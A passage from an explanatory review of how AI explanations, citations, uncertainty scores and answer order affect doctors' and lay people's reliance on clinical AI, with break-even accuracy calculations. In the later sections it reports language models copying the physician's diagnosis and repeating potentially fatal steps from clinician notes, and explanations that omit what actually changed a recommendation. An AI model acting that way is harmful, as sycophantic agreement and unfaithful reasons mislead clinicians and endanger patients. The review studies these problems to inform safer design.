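Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay people trusted a language model's answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had chosen the citations at random. They also cite an assessment that found that models' medical citations often fail to support the claims they are attached to, or even contradict them. The physicians in their own study were partly protected from this because they had to judge every passage before answering, and the researchers hid the names of the guidelines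 and the textbook. A doctor on a ward would see the name of a respected guideline and might not open it.

### Persuasive prose and visible research

Explanations can increase reliance on a model without being especially persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 lay people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. The language model GPT-4o made a prediction for each case. Some people saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

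Accuracy was much the same in every group, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. With extreme persuasion, reliance seemed to drop back, perhaps because people stopped believing such exaggerated prose. The extra reliance seems to have come largely from cases where GPT-4o was wrong, but the researchers looked at this only after seeing the main results.

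As in the skin cancer experiment, a plain explanation made lay people follow the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Unlike in that experiment, overall accuracy didn't improve, likely in part because GPT-4o was right only about 67% to 76% of the time on these tasks, so relying on it more helped less. A hospital that banned persuasive language from AI explanations could therefore still have most of the overreliance.

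Newer systems also let users see them search guidelines, use medical calculators and zoom in on images. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, had three physicians review 315 cases answered by OpenAI's o3 with such tools, by o3 without them, and by GPT-4o. The physicians preferred the reasoning of the tool-using version in 265 cases (84.1%). In 119 of those, the researchers attributed the preference mainly to that version's citations of guidelines and other literature.

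The tool-using version gave the right answer in 34.9% of cases, or about 110. So even if the physicians preferred its reasoning in all of those cases, at least 155 of the 265 lines of reasoning they preferred led to a wrong answer. They may have been choosing the better of two bad arguments, but their preference was still a poor sign that the answer was right.

The physicians were much better at judging the answers than the reasoning. When they ranked the three systems' final answers, they put the tool-using version first in about 105 of the 110 cases it got right, but in only 49 of the 205 it got wrong. Yan and colleagues count those 49 as over-reliance. That seems too harsh, because the physicians had to put one of the three answers first even if all were wrong, and they were not treating anyone.

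### How old the models are

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The skin study used a version of GPT-4V from March 2024. The radiology study used a preview of GPT-4 from February 2024, although its radiologists took part in late 2025. Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o in March 2025, and Yan and colleagues used o3 that June. Chanda and colleagues ran their experiment in 2026 but chose Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

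The choice of model greatly affects how often doctors see wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues also tested several models on questions from recent case reports, without physicians involved. With the same search system, GPT-5 answered 80.5% correctly and Llama 4 answered 62.2%. Based on the skin study's figures, written explanations are more worthwhile on average when the model is more accurate, because they help people more often and harm them less often.

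But a better model might also write more convincing explanations for the mistakes it still makes. Marusich and colleagues compared the explanations they used with those of newer models and do not expect people to react very differently. They based this guess on the text of the explanations, and nobody has repeated these experiments with the latest models.

### What expertise explains

The lay participants' results are the clearest evidence that an explanation is dangerous when the reader lacks medical knowledge. Xu, as quoted by Zewe, says this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks, so the experiment can't show that expertise caused the difference.

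To deal with this, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that they never got a case right when the AI was wrong. But people can get that label without deferring to the AI. Each physician saw only two or three such cases, so one who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three in four chance of getting them all wrong. Students who knew less would be even more likely to do so. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI, which Xu and colleagues take to mean that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

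Even experienced doctors can be misled. The radiologists in Spitzer's study averaged nearly 14 years of experience, but they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in a quarter to a third of cases when it came with a standard answer or step-by-step reasoning. Chanda's physicians, nearly half of whom had at least ten years' experience after training, gave up 17 of 48 right answers.

### What seeing the AI first explains

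Xu and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the AI's advice matters. Half the participants answered first and then saw the advice. The other half saw it straight away, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same for both orders, among both lay people and physicians.

Seeing the AI first seemed to increase the share of deferential participants. The share rose by 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which could be chance, and by 19.0 points among physicians with written explanations. The physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is roughly four people. According to the preprint's summary, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The data support only the weaker claim in the published summary, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger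 anchoring bias".

In the Milan mammogram study, radiologists without heat maps went along with the altered ratings about a third of the time, whether they gave their own rating before or after seeing the AI's. Doctors may still abandon an answer they have committed to. Chanda's physicians all answered before seeing the AI, yet on 15 occasions they gave up a right answer for a wrong one with a convincing citation.

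Having doctors answer before they see the advice may also have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions made physicians more accurate if they came before the physician had formed a view, but hardly helped afterwards. Doctors who have already made up their minds may be harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. So the order of answer and advice probably accounts for some over-reliance, but not for much of the disagreement between the three studies.

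### What checking explains

Fok's theory that explanations help when they let people check the answer fits these results best, as long as checking means more than confirming a detail. A lay person can see that a mole is lopsided but can't tell whether that makes it a melanoma. A radiologist can confirm each finding in GPT-4's reasoning and still not know whether the findings support the diagnosis. A physician can confirm that a guideline discusses the right disease and drug, but the guideline doesn't establish that the drug suits this patient.

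The citalopram software could produce an accurate citation of this last kind, for example by quoting a guideline which says that citalopram is effective for depression with marked anxiety. The doctor opens the guideline, finds the sentence and feels reassured. But the explanation still omits the woman's heart attack, and nothing in the quoted passage would remind the doctor of it.

Yan and colleagues describe a case in which a model's citation was useful to the doctor. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma came to an emergency department with a racing heart. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it started from the same recommendation, then searched for whether adenosine was safe for a patient with asthma. It found a warning that the drug can dangerously narrow the airways in such patients, cited a guideline and recommended verapamil instead.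 A doctor could check this recommendation in a minute because the source addressed the patient's asthma, the one fact that made adenosine a bad choice.

None of these studies gave doctors both right and wrong answers while varying whether the cited evidence supported the answer, only matched its topic, contradicted it or was absent. Chanda and colleagues propose such an experiment, which would show whether doctors can tell a passage that answers the question from one that is only about the same drug.

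## When to show an explanation and when to withhold it

Hospitals that already use AI have to decide what appears on a doctor's screen before anyone runs the ideal experiment. A rough calculation can help. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *g* the extra accuracy people gain from an explanation when the AI is right, and *h* the extra accuracy they lose from it when the AI is wrong. Both *g* and *h* compare the output with an explanation to the same output without one. Showing the explanation helps on average if

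*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *h*

Rearranged, this means that *a* must be higher than *h* / (*g* + *h*), the break-even accuracy.

In the mole experiment by Xu and colleagues, *g* was 4.8 percentage points and *h* was 6.5 for lay people who read written explanations, which gives the break-even accuracy of about 58% (6.5 / 11.3). This cut-off is this reference's own calculation, and Xu and colleagues did not derive one from their data. At their AI's accuracy of 83.3%, the formula gives a gain of 2.9 points. This necessarily matches the difference they observed, because both numbers come from the same answers.

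The break-even accuracy depends on the ratio of *h* to *g*. If the two are equal, it is 50%, and if *h* is twice *g*, it is 67%. The formula weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake that the explanation causes does three times as much harm as one that it prevents, *h* has to be multiplied by three, and the break-even accuracy for lay people rises from 58% to 80%. For software that might recommend citalopram after a heart attack, a factor of three is probably too low.

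For clinicians, even the signs of *g* and *h* are uncertain. In the pneumonia trial, heat maps seemed to help slightly with both accurate and biased models. If that effect is real, *h* is negative and the maps are worth showing at any accuracy. Xu's family doctors seemed to do slightly better without written explanations, which would favor withholding them at any accuracy, but either result could be due to chance. Specialists may benefit more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI without explanations.

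### When the AI is less accurate for one group

Suppose a hospital's software is right for 90% of its white patients and 50% of its Black patients, and that the people using it respond like Xu's lay participants. The table shows how many percentage points the AI would add to these users' accuracy, compared with when they decide alone.

| | White patients (AI 90% accurate) | Black patients (AI 50% accurate) |
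|---|---|---|
| Output alone | +6.3 | −3.0 |
| Output with explanation | +10.0 | −3.9 |
| Effect of the explanation | +3.7 | −0.9 |

If 800 of every 1,000 patients are white, the software is right for 82% of patients overall, and the explanation raises average accuracy by 2.8 points. A hospital that looked only at the average would show the explanation for every patient, which would leave its Black patients slightly worse off.

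Hiding the explanation would do little for them, though, because the output alone accounts for 3.0 of the 3.9 points they lose. The unexplained output raised lay people's accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong, so it improves on having no AI only if it is right more than 63% of the time (14.6 / 23.2). For a group for which the AI is right 50% of the time, the more important decision is whether to show the output at all.

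The example depends mostly on *g* and *h* being the same for both groups. It also assumes that they stay the same as the AI gets worse, although people who saw it fail half the time would presumably trust it less. Doctors may also respond quite differently from lay people looking at moles.

There is some reason to doubt the main assumption. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians on photographs of skin disease. After giving their own diagnoses, the physicians saw a suggestion from one of two AI systems. One was a real model with 47% accuracy. The other was the same model with many of its mistakes secretly corrected, which raised its accuracy to 84%. Each system was about equally accurate on light and dark skin.

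Before seeing any suggestion, the primary care physicians were about three points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The weaker system improved their accuracy overall but widened that gap by five points. It did not reliably widen the gap for dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. The experiment included no explanations, so it doesn't measure *g* or *h*. But it shows that an AI can be equally accurate for two groups and still help one more than the other, and the same could easily be true of an explanation.

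Xu and colleagues say that the 84% system narrowed the gap for primary care physicians, and conclude that more accurate AI makes care more equal. Groh and colleagues report the widening but do not highlight any narrowing. In Xu's own experiment, the measured gap for family doctors fell from 4.6 points to 2.9 with an AI that was right about 79% of the time, but those figures are too imprecise to show that the gap shrank. It is plausible that better AI narrows the gap, but there is stronger evidence that weaker AI can widen it.

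### Having the clinician answer first

A hospital could keep the explanation but ask the doctor to record her own diagnosis before she sees anything from the software. Xu and colleagues recommend this for clinicians, although final accuracy in their experiment was about the same in either order.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing physicians the AI's answer before and after they gave their own, in a trial with 70 American physicians. The AI, a customised version of GPT-4, gave its own diagnoses and could compare them with the physician's. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. But the AI was very good at these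 cases and the researchers planted no wrong advice, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first also added 92 seconds to a case that otherwise took ten and a half minutes. Clinics that can't spare the time may not get much protection from a hurried first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, time pressure appeared to increase the influence of the AI's advice on people's final judgements.

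A doctor who has already committed to an answer may also become too hard to persuade. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied nine teams of experienced trivia players, who answered each question before seeing suggestions from two AIs. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Trivia is very different from medicine, but a doctor with two AI tools could make the same mistake.

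Even the layout of the screen can affect whether doctors adopt an AI's suggestion. Physicians in Groh's study could keep their diagnoses, add the AI's suggestion to the list, or make it their leading diagnosis. When the button for keeping their diagnoses came first instead of last, they made the suggestion their leading diagnosis nine percentage points less often. Their leading diagnoses were also less accurate, by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care physicians. A design meant to protect doctors' own judgement can therefore lead to fewer correct diagnoses.

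Another problem with language models is that they may copy the doctor. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. Even so, when the model already had that answer, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases they checked, compared with 3% when the model answered first. The physician would then see her own opinion presented as a second opinion.

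In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases. Giving the models a clinician's notes that left out the correct diagnosis made them less likely to list it themselves, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 configurations. These notes also proposed some harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that experts had rated as potentially fatal, while a version of the newer Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

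The obvious remedy is to have the model answer before it receives the doctor's opinion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an idea to test, recording the doctor's and the model's judgements independently before sharing either. Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the clinician was unsure also helped. This recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes in the three newer models they tried, and kept the benefit of good notes.

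### Showing how uncertain the AI is

Software can display an uncertainty score next to its output, so that doctors know when to be sceptical. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and its uncertainty score. Six of the classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses.

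Everyone saw the uncertainty scores, so some of the 18 other responses may have been correct because of them. But the score was low for three of the six mistakes. A doctor who trusted it would have been more likely to accept those mistakes, and no warning based on it could have caught them. Xu's lay participants also saw how confident the AI was, and wrong diagnoses still misled many of them.

An AI's stated confidence may be least useful when people disagree with the AI, which is when they most need it. When players and their AIs disagreed in Gor's trivia study, using the AIs' confidence to pick the right answer was hardly better than chance.

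An uncertainty score is more helpful if it points to something the doctor can find out. Wang's method also estimates how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. In one case, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, and the method attributed about half of the uncertainty to the "yes" entered for smoking. An oncologist who saw this said that "yes" was not enough and that the doctor needed to know how much he smoked.

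Explaining the sources of a model's uncertainty can also mislead. When the model was wrong but had a low uncertainty score, seeing these sources made the experts more confident in the wrong classification in 4 of 15 responses. They said the sources matched their own doubts, and they seem to have taken agreement about what was difficult as a sign that the model had dealt with the difficulty.

Uncertainty scores also cause under-reliance if doctors treat them as a reason to ignore the output. Suppose the software marks 100 recommendations as uncertain, and 60 of them are right. A doctor who ignores all 100 avoids 40 wrong recommendations but misses 60 right ones, some of which she would not have thought of herself.

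### Reporting accuracy for each group of patients

A doctor could instead see how often the software has been right for patients like hers. In the example with two racial groups, she would see 90% for a patient from one group and 50% for a patient from the other, and the hospital could compare both figures with the break-even accuracy.

Few studies have tested whether such figures would change doctors' decisions, but Groh's experiment provides some indirect evidence. The researchers told physicians only that the AI was not perfectly accurate, but showed them the correct diagnosis after every image. On the 236 images for which the two systems made the same suggestion, primary care physicians changed their diagnoses 61% of the time with the more accurate system and 54% with the weaker one. For dermatologists, the rates were 47% and 40%. The physicians had apparently noticed which kind of system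 they were using, but they changed their diagnoses only seven percentage points more often with the better system, although it was 37 points more accurate.

Written accuracy figures might produce a larger adjustment, since nobody would have to estimate accuracy from a handful of cases. But they might also backfire, as in Correll's bar exam experiment, where a true but uninformative figure of 93.7% made a discriminatory model look credible. An average for a racial group can likewise hide poor performance in a smaller group within it.

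Accuracy estimates are less reliable for smaller groups of patients. If the software was right for 10 of 20 patients with a recent heart attack (50%), its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The break-even figure for lay people falls within that range, so either showing or hiding the explanation could be the right choice. The hospital should report the range or the number of patients alongside the 50%, even though busy doctors may look only at the percentage.

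Reporting a low accuracy figure also doesn't settle who is responsible for it. If a hospital knows its software is right for only half of its Black patients and shows that figure on the screen, it has passed the problem to the doctor. She can't improve the model, and if she ignores it, those patients lose whatever benefit it offered.

### Keeping explanations for auditors

If only auditors see an explanation, it takes none of the doctor's time and cannot sway her with a plausible but false reason. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, found three in which developers used explanations without showing them to clinicians and two in which clinicians saw them. The other 15 did not mention explanations. None of the studies tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them, so this research does not support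 either showing or withholding them.

The main drawback of withholding explanations from doctors is that auditors work too slowly to help the current patient. By the time an auditor discovers that the software ignores heart attacks, the woman with depression may have been taking citalopram for weeks. Doctors may also reject more good advice if they can't see any reason for it.

If only auditors can see the explanations, a doctor will also find it harder to account for her decision, because she can't tell a patient why the software recommended a drug. Where the law gives the patient a right to an explanation, the hospital will have to produce one later, so it should store the inputs and software version behind each output. Otherwise an update could make the original reasons impossible to recover. In the United States, a product could also lose its exemption from device regulation if doctors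 can't see the basis for its recommendations.

### Testing explanations before release

Developers could test an explanation before any doctor sees it, as they test the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities and argues that no single measure is enough for every use.

Research on explanations for medical images has mostly measured understanding and trust, which are easier to ask about than safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 33 studies that measured whether clinicians could understand the explanations, 25 of which reported a positive effect. It also counts 33 that measured trust, with 24 positive results. Only six studies measured safety. Two found that explanations improved it, two found that they made it worse,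 and the other two had mixed results or found no effect. A product could therefore pass the usual tests without anyone learning whether it was safe.

Developers could test faithfulness by running Afolabi's hint experiment on their own software. If the explanation usually leaves out a hint that changed the recommendation, doctors should not be given that explanation as the software's reason.

Developers could measure *g* and *h* directly by giving doctors right and wrong outputs, with and without the explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for trials that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends recording when clinicians override the AI and whether the AI fails for particular groups.

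This is more practical with written cases than on a ward, because the researchers can choose how many outputs are wrong. Suppose an explanation raises the share of wrong advice that doctors follow from 30% to 40%. To detect that reliably, a test would need roughly 360 decisions about wrong advice with the explanation and 360 without it. If each doctor saw five wrong outputs, 72 doctors in each half of the test would supply that many decisions, but the test would need somewhat more doctors because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. Measuring *h* separately for Black and white patients would require about 720 decisions for each group.

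Developers would need to repeat at least part of the test after a major update, since a new model may make different mistakes or explain them more convincingly. They should also include junior doctors in the test. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on collapsed lungs, cites earlier work in which the least experienced readers gained most from correct AI output and lost most from incorrect output. If *g* and *h* are both twice as large for junior doctors, they have the same break-even accuracy as senior doctors, but a wrong decision about whether to show them the explanation does twice as much harm.

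### Withholding the output where the model is weak

When a model is inaccurate for some group of patients, the hospital can switch it off for that group. In the example with two racial groups, this would avoid the full 3.9-point loss of accuracy for Black patients, whereas hiding the explanation would avoid only 0.9 points of it.

Gor's trivia players had a similar option in one part of the game, where AI teammates could answer for the team and players could mute any they didn't trust. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs active. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had lost the team points. A hospital that waits for its doctors to complain about a model will probably also act late, possibly after the model has harmed patients.

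Using one accuracy cut-off everywhere would be a mistake, because a mediocre model can still help doctors who are less accurate than it is. The weaker system in Groh's experiment was right on about 57% of images of the eight main diseases, below the 63% that lay people needed to benefit from an unexplained output. It still raised primary care physicians' accuracy on those diseases from 13% to 22%. Wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by only about one point, partly because the physicians had made few correct diagnoses to begin with.

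Withholding the output is also the most complete form of under-reliance, because nobody benefits when the model is right. If the hospital used race to decide which patients' doctors see the output, it would give one group less support and might breach discrimination rules. Less support might be better for those patients than bad advice, but the hospital would still owe them a model that works. It would also have to make sure that doctors don't mistake a withheld output for a sign of low risk, which is what no warning normally means in a system that warns of sepsis.

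The hospital could set the citalopram software to withhold recommendations for anyone who has had a recent heart attack. Doctors would readily understand a restriction based on a medical condition, and the screen could show the reason: "Not tested in enough patients with a recent heart attack."
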